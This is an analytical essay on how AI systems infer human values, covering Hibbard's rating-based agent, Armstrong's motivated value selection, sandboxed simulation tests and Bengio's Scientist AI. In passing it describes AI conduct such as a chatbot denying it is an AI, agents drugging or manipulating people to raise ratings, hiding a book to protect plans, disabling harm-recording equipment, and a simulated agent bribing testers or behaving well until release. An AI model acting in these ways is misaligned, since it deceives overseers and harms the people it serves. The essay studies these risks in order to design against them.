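*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) describes a system that watches everything a person does on a computer, for example through screenshots. It writes plain-language statements about the person's habits, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. In evaluations these levels were well calibrated, meaning that statements with 70% confidence, for example, are right about 70% of the time. The system is close to a small-scale observing agent, although Shaikh also connected it to an assistant that acts on what the system learns.

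Other systems predict a user's next few clicks. In an example from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), someone keeps switching between a cricket match and the charts of a machine-learning experiment, and one of the model's predictions has nearly the same pattern of switching.

*Behavior2Value* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer people's values from shopping records on the Chinese site Taobao. Each of its 5,440 cases consists of a purchase and the shopper's actions in the same product category over the preceding day, 341 on average. The task is to identify which of 28 values, such as convenience or trust in a brand, the behaviour shows. The paper's model considers one value at a time and decides whether the record supports it, doesn't support it, or is insufficient to tell. It identified the main value correctly in 65.2% of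 test cases, compared with 63.2% for the general-purpose model Kimi K2.6, and had a larger lead at finding all the values in a case. Leaving the "insufficient" option out of training made it worse on every measure reported.

"Correctly" here means that the model agreed with three psychology experts, who had also inferred the values from the shoppers' behaviour without asking the shoppers. If a woman reads forty reviews of a kettle because it is a present for someone hard to please, the experts and the model may both conclude that she dislikes risk, and the model's answer will count as correct even if she doesn't. Hou and colleagues warn that checking reviews does not always indicate an aversion to risk.

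*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well an AI model could infer people's values from their chats. Twenty volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, exchanged messages for about a month with Day, a chatbot designed to behave like a curious friend. An AI model then read the chats and predicted each volunteer's answers to a standard 57-question survey of values. Its predictions agreed moderately with the volunteers' own answers when both were averaged into broader values, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. When the volunteers compared a chart of their own answers with a chart of the AI's, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred their own.

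Day is probably the closest yet to one of Hibbard's surrogates, since it talked with each person separately and left the analysis to another stage. Its record had gaps that a surrogate's would also have. One volunteer remarked that anyone who heard mostly about her job would form an impression of her based on it. Another noticed that, on subjects he had never raised, the AI assumed he cared most about technology and mathematics. Day also behaved less innocently than Hibbard's description of surrogates suggests, and in one exchange it denied being an AI.

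A stronger test of inferred values is whether they predict something else that people do. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes an earlier project that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Users with less similar profiles tended to disagree with each other more. The profiles therefore contain real information about people, though this doesn't show that each value is labelled correctly.

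People also behave differently in different company. *Value Faces* (2026) presents a tool that infers a person's values from their digital traces and shows how those values vary across relationships. A daughter who is cautious with her father and reckless with her friends may not have a single profile for a system to recover. If the system observes her mostly at home with her father, it will learn the cautious profile.

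### Looking inside the language model

A chatbot may also encode facts about its user that never appear in its replies. Researchers can look for them with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the chatbot's *activations*, the numbers its neural network computes while processing text. To look for age, they would collect conversations with users of known ages and train the probe to predict a user's age from the activations. The designers of a surrogate could use probes to check what it encodes about the person it models.

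A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by *steering*, which means altering the activations to see whether the output changes. An obvious choice is to push the activations in the direction that the probe found. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this for truthfulness and sentiment rather than for facts about users. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best steered it. If the same is true of facts about users, designers who pushed along their age probe and saw little change could wrongly conclude that age made no difference to the replies.

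A probe for values has an additional problem, because training it requires people whose values the researchers already know, and values are harder to verify than ages. The researchers would probably use questionnaire answers instead, so the probe would learn to predict those answers.

### Answers, choices and considered values

None of these methods measures what a person would value after careful reflection. The surveys record stated answers, the games and computer logs record choices, and the shopping labels record an expert's opinion. If the daughter says on two occasions that popularity matters more to her than anything else, a simulation that predicts this answer is scored as fully correct, even if an hour's thought would change her mind. Dividing the simulation's score by her consistency doesn't correct for this, because she gave the same mistaken answer both times. A record of her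 choices wouldn't be enough either, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that wants can't be distinguished from errors using behaviour alone.

One could show people their portraits and ask whether they agree, much as Hibbard proposes that his system question the people it models. Volunteers in the chatbot study did something similar. After seeing the AI's reasons for each of its 57 answers, some reconsidered their view of what it could do, and 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues caution that a persuasive explanation can convince people whether or not it is accurate. Someone persuaded to accept a mistaken portrait may start to describe themselves in its terms, and the next questionnaire will then appear to confirm it.

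## Deciding with the learned model: Hibbard's acting agent and his simulator

Hibbard's acting agent asks modelled people, rather than real ones, what they value. To compare two ways of running a household, it uses the observing agent's report to simulate each one and has the simulated family rate the results from 0 to 1. These ratings become the agent's utility function. Hibbard also suggested a more cautious use of the report, in which designers run a proposed AI system inside the model and see what future it tries to bring about before letting it act on the real world.

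### Asking a simulated person

Let z′ be one possible history of the world model's hidden states up to some future time. Because the record includes people's conversations with the surrogates, the model can take a spoken question as input and produce a spoken reply. The acting agent asks a modelled person d to rate their recent experience. The model is partly random, so the answer can vary, and Hibbard takes an average:

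u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Each z″ is a continuation of z′ in which the person answers within a time limit, and w(z″) is the answer.

Suppose that at the end of a simulated week, the father has a 50% chance of answering 0.8, a 30% chance of answering 0.4, and a 20% chance of leaving the room without answering. His rating is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.8, or 0.65. Dividing by 0.8, the probability that he answers, leaves out the runs in which he doesn't. But he may be more likely to walk out if he is furious about his week, and counting walking out as zero would lower his rating to 0.52.

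Hibbard thinks that some people, such as young children, are not competent to give ratings, and he would use ratings from the models of their parents instead. If the designers put the teenage daughter in this group, the rating for how much she minds being woken would come from the model of her father.

The agent uses the probabilities of the state histories without having to interpret what any state means or how the states explain behaviour, so nobody has to find values inside the program. Hibbard designed it this way because people don't know how to understand human behaviour by examining such a program.

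This avoids some of the trouble with inferring reward functions. Two programs that make the same predictions give the same ratings, even if they work differently inside. A daughter who wants to skip breakfast and a daughter who wants breakfast but always acts against her wishes would also give the same answer, so the agent doesn't have to decide which of them it is modelling. But the agent still needs a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, in this case that a high rating means the future is good for the person who gives the rating.

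### An incentive to change people

An agent that maximises these ratings can raise them by improving people's lives or by altering the people. Say the father would rate a dull, closely monitored life at 0.2 today, but at 0.95 after the agent had spent a year drugging him. The formula above scores this future at 0.95, because it uses the drugged father's rating. Hibbard made a similar mistake in 2001, when he suggested that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. He later acknowledged that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness.

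His repair is to have people as they are now judge the later world. If z is the history of hidden states up to the present, the rating becomes

u_d(z, z′) = Σ P(z″ | z) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z)

The continuations now start from z instead of z′, so the father who answers is the one the agent has not yet drugged.

The father has to find out about the later world before he can judge it, so the agent connects two copies of the model. One copy stops at the present and contains the father, and the other runs on to the later date. The agent shows him pictures and sounds from a short period at the end of the later history. He chooses where to look, the agent fetches that view from the later copy, and they repeat this until he gives a rating. In the example, he sees himself sitting contentedly under a camera and rates that future 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by drugging him.

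The record doesn't fully determine the present hidden states, so the agent averages over the possibilities. If there is a 70% chance that the father is rested and would answer 0.6, and a 30% chance that he is tired and would answer 0.3, his average rating is 0.51. The agent also averages over the possible hidden states of the later world. It then uses the result as the utility u(h) in the usual planning formulas.

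Only people who are alive when the agent makes its plan give ratings, so it can't improve its score by creating people who are easy to please. The agent would have to consider far too many futures for real people to rate. Even simulated people couldn't rate every one, so Hibbard suggests having them rate a random sample. He also suggests splitting the model into modules, so that a conversation with one person doesn't require simulating everyone.

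### Combining the ratings

Suppose the agent is choosing between two futures for three adults. In future A, the father and mother are delighted and the grandmother is miserable. In future B, all three are moderately content.

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mother | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Grandmother | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.600 |
| Lowest rating | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean of square roots | 0.738 | 0.775 |

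A has the higher mean. Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings. But an agent that couldn't combine them would have to serve one person, making that person a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 on each rating to the principle of one person, one vote.

He also considers an alternative based on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should most benefit the worst-off. An agent that maximised the lowest rating would choose B. However, it would help only the least contented person, and Hibbard points out that even the most progressive societies help other people too. If that person were inconsolable, nothing the agent did would count as an improvement.

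His compromise is to transform each rating before averaging:

U = (1/N) · Σ f(u_d)

Here N is the number of people, and f is a function that always rises but gets flatter as ratings increase, so raising a low rating adds more than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation. The square root is close to what he describes, although it is infinitely steep at zero, which his definition rules out. With square roots, the agent chooses B. If the grandmother's rating of A rose from 0.1 to 0.19, it would choose A again. Hibbard doesn't specify f, so the designers would decide how well the agent protects a minority by choosing f.

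The comparison with voting is imperfect because someone who uses the whole scale has more influence than someone who stays near the middle. Suppose the father and mother both rate A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, while the grandmother rates A at 1 and B at 0. Two of the three prefer B, but A has the higher mean, 0.63 to 0.37. The simulated grandmother isn't rating tactically, but if the real one knew the rule, she could spend a year exaggerating her preferences to her surrogate to gain influence.

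The function f also gives more weight to people who give low ratings, whatever their reason. If f is the square root, someone who rates two futures at 0 and 0.1 has about six times as much influence on the choice as someone who rates them at 0.9 and 1. The first person may be much worse off or may just be harder to please. Hibbard accepts that ratings are subjective but prefers them to objective measures of welfare, which would depend on rules and on other people's judgement and might therefore be ambiguous or corrupt.

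### A predicted answer is still only an answer

Even a perfect model of the father would only predict what he would say, including his mistakes. The men who gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had turned down were making a mistake psychologists call *choice blindness*. An accurate model of those men would produce the same false explanations.

Hibbard replies that his agent asks people to rate many particular futures separately, rather than to describe their values. Many of these futures would never have occurred to them when writing a list. This is a good reply to part of the problem, because the men went wrong when they explained a choice, and a rating is more like the choice itself. But many of them didn't notice that they had the wrong photograph, which suggests that their preferences were already weak. A rating given after a short tour of an unfamiliar world may reflect an equally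 weak preference.

Ratings also depend on how the question is presented. Hibbard notes that people's values vary with their recent experience and that quick, intuitive values can differ from those they reach by slow thought. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, mentions two well-known cases, one in which someone can pull a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person, and another in which they can push someone in front of the train. The cases are formally similar, but people tend to react to them differently. In Hibbard's design, the software has to display the later world in some way, and a tour that begins in a hospital may lead to a different rating from one that begins in a park.

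Such errors matter more when an agent searches for the highest rating. Suppose a thousand futures all deserve a rating of 0.5, but a person's ratings are typically off by 0.1. The highest rating will be about 0.82, and the agent will choose that future because of the error. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out their inconsistencies. With a hundred people whose errors are independent, the highest average rating would be only about 0.53. But averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If almost everyone is impressed by clean streets and smiling faces, and the tour covers only a short period, the agent will favour futures that look good on a short tour.

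The simulated people may also be inaccurate. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how individuals differ on new questions, and how someone would rate life in forty years is such a question. The surrogates could help by regularly asking people to rate imagined scenes, so that the record contained examples of the task, but they couldn't record reactions to a technology that nobody has thought of.

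Distant futures nevertheless have a large effect on the agent's choices, because Hibbard wants a discount close to 1 so that long-term consequences count. With one step a day and a discount of 0.9999, days more than ten years away carry 69% of the total weight. Most of the agent's utility would then come from the part of the future that the record provides the least evidence about. Hibbard concedes that people judge a world less accurately by viewing it than by living in it, but he thinks it reasonable to expect that people as a whole will give catastrophes low ratings. That is plausible for catastrophes they can see, but their ratings are harder to rely on when the choice is between two unfamiliar ways of life.

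### Old values and new ones

Hibbard has the agent relearn people's values regularly, because people as modelled today will not be suitable judges forever. He asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the present world. He had already recommended regular relearning in 2012, but warned that letting the utility function change could also be risky.

If the agent averaged only the ratings of living people, it could raise the average by killing dissatisfied people. In future A, killing the grandmother would raise the score from 0.633 to 0.9. Hibbard counts the ratings of the dead as zero, so killing her would instead lower the score to 0.6. This drop is small, so most of the protection has to come from how people, including the grandmother while she is alive, rate a future in which the agent kills her.

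Updating also gives the agent a reason to interfere with what it will learn. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection* and illustrates it with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes are good and a 50% chance that only deaths are, and it can ask which is good before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which have an expected value of 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present mixture of values, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking therefore has an expected value of 1, so the agent doesn't ask.

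The agent goes wrong by judging its later actions by its present values. Asking is worth 2 when judged by the values it would have after hearing the answer. But correcting this doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values remain evenly split until someone tells it the answer. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a rule he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. The probability an agent gives to any set of values now must equal the average probability it expects to give them later, whatever it does. The same must hold given any further fact. An agent that could predict the answer "cake" would therefore already value only cakes. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent and suspected that the rule might be too strict.

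He lists several ways an agent could influence the answers it gets, such as asking leading questions or waiting until people are tired. Hibbard's agent has less opportunity to do this because it questions simulated people by a fixed procedure. But the next model will come from a record of real people, whom the agent acts on every day. If it expected the father to read a book that would turn him against cameras in the kitchen, it could protect its present plans by hiding the book.

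Hibbard initially responds by making the updates part of the agent's definition, so that the agent doesn't choose whether to make them. He recognises that the agent might then act to remove them from its definition. Armstrong's alternative is to compensate the agent for each change. When its utility function changes from u to v, the new function is

v − E(v) + E(u)

where E(u) is the value it would have expected if it had kept u, and E(v) is the value it expects under v. If these are 10 and 4, the agent receives a constant 6 along with its new utility function, so it has no reason to resist the change or to seek it. But this makes it indifferent to its own later values. It would sacrifice anything it is going to value tomorrow for a tiny gain today. It also has no reason to look after the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other agents that lack one.

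In the book's final version, Hibbard replaces planning far ahead with learning from experience. The agent records each of its actions and a score for how well things went afterward. The scores come from people as they were just before the action. The agent learns to predict these scores and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Because the people giving the scores change over time, the agent learns how values are updated as part of learning how scores arise. Hibbard argues that this gives the agent less reason to tamper with its own definition.

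Hibbard adds a filter to stop the agent from raising its scores by changing people. After each action, the agent compares how people before and after it would rate the same events. If the later people give higher ratings, the action may have made them easier to please, so its score becomes zero. Hibbard offers three versions of this test. Suppose the later ratings differ from the earlier ones by −0.2 after one year, 0 after two and +0.1 after three. The strictest version rejects the action because one of the differences is positive. Another uses the average difference, which is negative, and accepts the action. The third gives more weight to later years (−0.2 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = +0.1) and rejects it.

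The filter can't distinguish manipulation from education. If the agent teaches the grandmother to read music and she comes to enjoy concerts, she will rate a year of concerts more highly than she would have before, and the lessons will count against the agent. Yet Hibbard expects advanced AI to improve education and hopes this will change people's values for the better. The filter also attributes any change in ratings after an action to that action. If people became more generous with their ratings for some unrelated reason, it could reject harmless actions, and if they became less generous, it could accept manipulative ones. The problem of hidden common causes therefore also affects the part of the design meant to protect people from the agent.

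This version also requires more than observation. Hibbard has the agent's designers force it to undergo improvements, damage and other events before it may choose freely, so that it can learn how these events affect its scores.

### The claim about extinction

In 2012, Hibbard wrote that he could not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he claimed that none of its unintended instrumental actions would cause human extinction. He argued that because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, the agent's utility function does too. The agent acts to increase its utility, so he concluded that it would not choose an action that kills everyone.

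This argument shows that an agent with accurate predictions would not cause extinction on purpose when it had a better option, but it doesn't cover mistakes. Hibbard describes an agent that confuses a pistol with a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. An agent with much more power could make a similar mistake about something everyone depends on.

The argument also doesn't rule out gambling. Suppose everyone rates their present life at 0.60. A new technology would permanently raise every rating to 0.63 if it worked, but would kill everyone at once if it failed. If extinction counts as 0, an agent that maximises the mean rating will use the technology as long as the chance of failure is below about 4.8%. If it uses the square roots of the ratings, the limit is about 2.4%. Either figure would horrify most people, but they rate only the possible outcomes, and the agent weighs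 the risks itself. A scale with no lower limit would let extinction count for more, but it would also let one person's rating outweigh everyone else's.

Discounting weakens the protection further. With the discount of 0.9999 a day, everything that happens more than five hundred years from now carries about a hundred-millionth of the total weight. The agent would therefore accept extinction that far in the future for a very small benefit today.

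Hibbard words his claims more carefully in the later book, where he makes the agent's safety depend on accurate predictions and accurate models of people's values, and says he is assuming both. He also calls his design's complexity a weakness, since it combines eight separate remedies for different problems and probably contains errors. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could prove the design ethical. Instead, he suggests estimating the errors in the agent's model and utility function and letting it act only once they are small enough. He also wants to test proposed agents before anyone uses them.

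### Running an agent inside the model

Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* described a system for such tests in 2012. The observing agent learns a world model as before, which then serves as a simulated world. Designers supply a proposed agent, which has its own utility function and discount. The agent chooses an action, the model draws an observation at random according to its probabilities, and they alternate until a fixed end time.

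The designers can then explore the result like an interactive map, moving through space and time and watching what happens to people. Hibbard based the idea partly on Vis5D, a program he had worked on that lets scientists explore weather simulations. The system could also calculate statistics about people's health, wealth and intelligence. For example, the head of the company with electronic companions could test the instruction to maximise profits and see whether the simulated customers ended up in debt.

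These simulations show the future that the agent expects to bring about, which is useful because a harmful goal may look harmless as a formula. Hibbard doesn't claim that they would predict the future accurately, and the model can be wrong about many details and still reveal such a goal. If the simulated agent makes everyone dependent on their companions in run after run, the designers have good reason to reject its utility function, even if the real agent would create that dependence differently.

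The test is much worse at finding mistaken beliefs. In the 2012 version, the agent plans with the same model that serves as its world, so any error in the model is also in the simulation. For example, if the model treats a pistol as a hair dryer, the simulation will show the agent safely drying its hair with the pistol.

Hibbard's agent gets no utility from anything after the end time. This cutoff is a safety measure, because it leaves the agent nothing to gain from influencing later events. But it also changes how the agent behaves near the end. Ignoring the discount, for example, an agent in a thirty-year simulation has no reason after year twenty to make an investment that pays back a tenth of its cost each year. Hibbard therefore recommends running the simulation beyond the period the designers want to study. A longer run still wouldn't reveal a harmful plan whose benefits come only after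 the cutoff, because the simulated agent has no reason to begin it.

Because the model is partly random, one run shows only one possible future. Hibbard proposes running an *ensemble*, a large set of simulations that designers can compare, as meteorologists do with forecasts. If 1% of the possible futures contain a disaster, there is a 37% chance that none of a hundred runs will show one. With three hundred runs, the chance falls to 5%. The designers must also notice the disaster, which could be difficult if it happens gradually, such as a million people slowly losing touch with their friends.

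### Bribes and temptation

The proposed agent may learn from the model that it is in a simulation and that people will look at the results. If its utility function referred to the real world, it might try to manipulate those people. Hibbard therefore defines its utility only in terms of the simulated world. He argues that such an agent would not fake good behavior in the test to get released, because its utility does not depend on the world outside.

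The agent might still want outside help. It could have a simulated character hold up a sign on which the agent offers to work for the designers in the real world if they change the simulation to increase its utility. To prevent this, Hibbard forbids anyone to view a simulation before it has finished, so anyone who reads the sign is too late to help the agent. The whole ensemble should also finish before anyone looks at any part of it. Otherwise, agents in simulations running at the same time might communicate through the people watching them. Hibbard calls these issues subtle and doesn't claim to have resolved them completely.

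His argument works only if the designers know what the agent is trying to achieve. They know this if they write its utility function as a formula with a cutoff. If they instead train the agent to care only about the simulation, it may end up caring about something else, and it might then have a reason to behave well until its release.

Hibbard thinks the people who use the system are the greatest risk. Even without a bribe, they can realise that a powerful agent could serve their private interests if they connected it to the real world. He compares the problem to the control of nuclear weapons, where people may also be the weakest link. In the book, he recommends addressing this temptation prominently in the training and culture of everyone who tests advanced AI, and publishing the test results.

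Publishing the full results of a simulation could itself be dangerous. They contain every action the agent took and how each modelled person responded. If the simulated agent maximises profits, the results would be a detailed example of how to manipulate a population, based on models of its actual members. The designers, or anyone else with access to the results, could follow parts of that example without ever releasing the agent.

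## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to explain and not to act

Hibbard's observing agent learns a model for an acting agent to use. A later proposal, *Scientist AI*, leaves out the acting agent and treats the model as the finished product. It comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Bengio and his coauthors argue that AI agents with goals of their own could escape human control, and that a system trained only to explain its data could provide many of the same benefits.

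A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference component uses the theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. Suppose the system gives 70% weight to a theory in which the daughter has a 90% chance of catching her bus, and 30% weight to one in which she has a 40% chance. Its answer is then 75% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4).

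Scientist AI has three proposed uses. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments. It could estimate how likely each action proposed by another AI system is to cause harm, and block the riskiest. Researchers could also use it to work out how to build more capable AI safely.

### Claims, facts and values

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The predictor works only with statements that are either true or false. Before training, another program sorts the data into direct observations, such as measurements and proofs, and *communication acts*, which record that somebody said something. If the daughter texts a friend on Tuesday that she hates breakfast, the data record only that she wrote this on that day. The predictor assigns a probability to the statement that she hates breakfast.

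A second network, the *Explainer*, generates unobserved facts that might account for the records. Whenever someone makes a claim, one of these possible explanations must be that the claim is true. For example, the daughter may have written the message because she hates breakfast, or because she was late and wanted an excuse. The predictor then estimates the probability of each explanation.

Most of the data for Scientist AI already exists as documents and measurements, whereas Hibbard's proposal needs recordings of people's lives and a surrogate to talk with each of them. Scientist AI is therefore much less intrusive, but it would have less information about any particular family. It also has no special protection against hidden causes, because sorting records into claims and observations doesn't show which causal theory is true.

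Scientist AI also requires less knowledge of values. Hibbard's acting agent has to rate every future it might bring about, while a system that checks proposed actions needs only a definition of the harm to avoid. Defining harm is still difficult. Bengio and his coauthors say that a definition that could withstand an agent's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their predictor can use an imperfect one, because the definition affects only which answers the system withholds.

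If the definition refers to what someone wants, Scientist AI again faces the difficulty of inferring wants from behaviour. It could keep the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations of the skipped breakfast and would at least report its uncertainty, but the explanations' relative weights would come from the prior.

The predictor takes no actions of its own. People act on its answers, or a separate program called the *scaffold* does. The scaffold calls the predictor and decides whether to release each answer. In Hibbard's design, by contrast, surrogates act while the observing agent learns, and an acting agent takes over afterwards.

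### Keeping the theories that disagree

Hibbard's agent keeps a single program, λ(h). For the 3 a.m. reminder, that program predicts only that the daughter goes back to sleep. A system that also keeps the longer program, in which she stops speaking to her father, gives that outcome an 11% chance. This figure still comes from the prior, but it may be high enough to block the reminder.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a system should use such a collection of theories when one is true but nobody knows which. A system that follows the majority of theories may approve a harmful action when the true theory is in the minority. Always following the theory that predicts the most harm would prevent this, but would let even a very implausible theory block any action. Their solution takes into account how plausible each theory is.

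Let H be the harm, x the proposed action and its circumstances, D the data, and τ a theory. The *cautious theory* is the one with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm:

τ̃ = argmax P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ)

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one source, the theories all predict different data, and the true theory τ* has a prior weight above zero. Then, with probability 1, there is some number of observations after which

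P(H | x, τ*) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃)

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one and stays so. Any other theory is then less probable, so its product of probability and predicted harm can be larger only if it predicts more harm. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product, so the true chance of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate.

### Three theories of a drug

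Suppose an AI agent at the clinic proposes giving a new drug to the next patient. The system starts with a 50% weight on the theory that the drug is safe, with a 1% chance of a serious reaction; 30% on the theory that it is risky, with a 10% chance; and 20% on the theory that it is toxic, with a 60% chance. Each time a patient takes the drug without a serious reaction, the system multiplies these weights by 0.99, 0.9 and 0.4 respectively, then rescales them to add up to one.

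The last column of the table uses a second method, explained below, that also works for dependent data.

| Patients without a reaction | Weights: safe, risky, toxic | Average estimate | Cautious theory's estimate | Shortlist estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 15.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 64%, 32%, 4% | 6.3% | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 70%, 29%, 0.8% | 4.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 19 | 91%, 9%, almost 0 | 1.8% | 1% | 10% |
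| 44 | 99%, 0.9%, almost 0 | 1.1% | 1% | 1% |

Before any patient takes the drug, the three products are 0.005, 0.03 and 0.12. The toxic theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 60%. After two patients take the drug without a reaction, the risky theory has the largest product. After nineteen, the safe theory does, and the cautious estimate is 1%, which is lower than the plain average.

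If the drug is really risky, the chance of nineteen patients in a row without a reaction is about 13.5%, and the estimate would then be ten times too low. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that the estimate will eventually be high enough, without limiting how many patients that takes.

The second method covers *dependent data*, where earlier events affect later observations, as when an agent's choices determine what it sees next. The true theory may never dominate in this case, but its weight is unlikely to collapse. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by weight and make a shortlist. A theory is on the shortlist if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

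α < δ · P(τ*)

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory is on the shortlist at every step. The highest estimate of harm on the shortlist is then never below the true chance.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The lowest prior in the example is 0.2, so α must be below 0.01, and the table uses 0.009. The toxic theory leaves the shortlist after four patients without a reaction, and the risky theory after forty-four. If the drug is risky, the chance of forty-four patients in a row without a reaction is about 1%.

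Suppose the clinic allows treatment when the estimated risk is below 5%. It would allow treatment after three patients without a reaction if it used the average, after nineteen if it used the cautious theory, and after forty-four if it used the shortlist. The extra safety depends on someone else treating those patients, since the agent can't while the rule blocks treatment.

A simpler bound for dependent data divides the largest product by δ · P(τ*). Its limit on the risk starts at 1,200%, which rules out nothing, and is still 99% after forty-four patients without a reaction.

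### The price of the guarantee

All these results require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. If the drug is dangerous only when taken with grapefruit juice and none of the theories includes diet, even data from a million patients may not reveal the risk to the next one. The second method also requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, the prior in Hibbard's book gives it a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the shortlist could then contain so many strange theories that one of them predicts disaster from almost anything.

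Bengio and his coauthors tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which features affect an arm's average reward. The machine explodes if a reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The team ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting.

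With a very small α, the shortlist method blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Because each theory's prior is 1/1,024, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the guaranteed version would be useful in practice.

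Even a rule that used the true theory did badly when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. Twenty-five actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one. A limit on each action has to be much stricter if the agent will act many times.

The shortlist has another advantage over a single best theory. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts only *recorded* harm. As long as the recording equipment works, both fit the data equally well and their relative weights don't change. If an agent later disabled the equipment, the second theory would predict no harm. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to be on the shortlist, so the system could block the first attempt at tampering if tampering qualifies as harm under the first theory.

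### Forecasts that change what happens

People act on predictions, so a system that only predicts can still affect the world. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing this month, but a published forecast above 50% would make depositors rush to withdraw their money, raising the chance to 99%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would then both be accurate if published. Their expected squared errors would be 0.16 and about 0.01, because an almost certain failure is easier to predict. If engineers rewarded the system for later accuracy, they would favor the 99% forecast, which would make the bank almost certain to fail.

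Bengio and colleagues respond in the 2026 paper by forbidding training on the results of the system's own forecasts. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset and is scored only on how well it explains that dataset. Hibbard's Proposition 7.1 offers the same protection, since its record is complete before the search begins. Bengio and colleagues also forbid engineers from choosing between versions of the predictor based on their accuracy after release. Hibbard's scheme lacks this rule, so engineers who kept the best-scoring learner year after year might end up selecting for influence over the outcomes being predicted.

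A future version can learn from later events, but only as ordinary observations. It would learn about a world that earlier forecasts had changed. It would not be rewarded for changing the world further, but it might learn patterns that exist only because people believed the earlier forecasts.

The 2025 proposal adds another safeguard, which is to ask what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on the world. For the bank, the answer is 20%, and publishing it does no harm. But such an answer can become wrong once people read it. Suppose the eight o'clock bus has a 90% chance of being overcrowded if nobody sees a forecast, but any published forecast above 50% persuades enough passengers to leave earlier that the chance falls to 30%. The safeguard would produce a forecast of 90%, which would be three times too high once it was published.

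The 2026 design also allows forecasts that take their own publication into account. It treats publication as an intervention, just as a model in the game with the prize and the frog has to treat its own choice of box. Ideally, the published number q satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(the forecast is q))

where Q is the predictor's probability for the event y in context x. For the bank, both 20% and 99% satisfy this equation. The scaffold has to choose between them by a rule that people have written and checked, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. For the bus, no number satisfies it. A forecast just over 50% comes closest, and it is still about 20 points too high.

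This keeps the choice out of the predictor's training, but somebody still has to make it. A rule for choosing between 20% and 99% determines whether the bank survives, even if every forecast it permits is honest.

### Does predicting agents create one?

To predict people well, a system has to represent their plans and deceptions. A language model trained to continue human text may go further and imitate the drives expressed in it. Separating claims from facts is supposed to prevent this imitation. For example, the sentence "I will never let them switch me off" is recorded as something a character in a novel said, and the predictor's task is to explain why the character said it, not to continue the speech.

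This depends on the predictor learning what the unobserved facts mean. Outside science and mathematics, most of its data would be communication acts, so it might learn to answer "is this true?" with what people usually say. Bengio and his coauthors expect it to learn the facts instead, because a single fact can explain many separate claims. A closed bridge, for example, explains the road signs, the complaints and the late buses. They present this as an assumption for researchers to test. It is weaker for someone's private wishes, which leave less independent evidence than a closed bridge does.

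Training might also produce a scheming predictor by accident. Bengio and his coauthors offer a theorem about this. Divide all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply the share in a group. At any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

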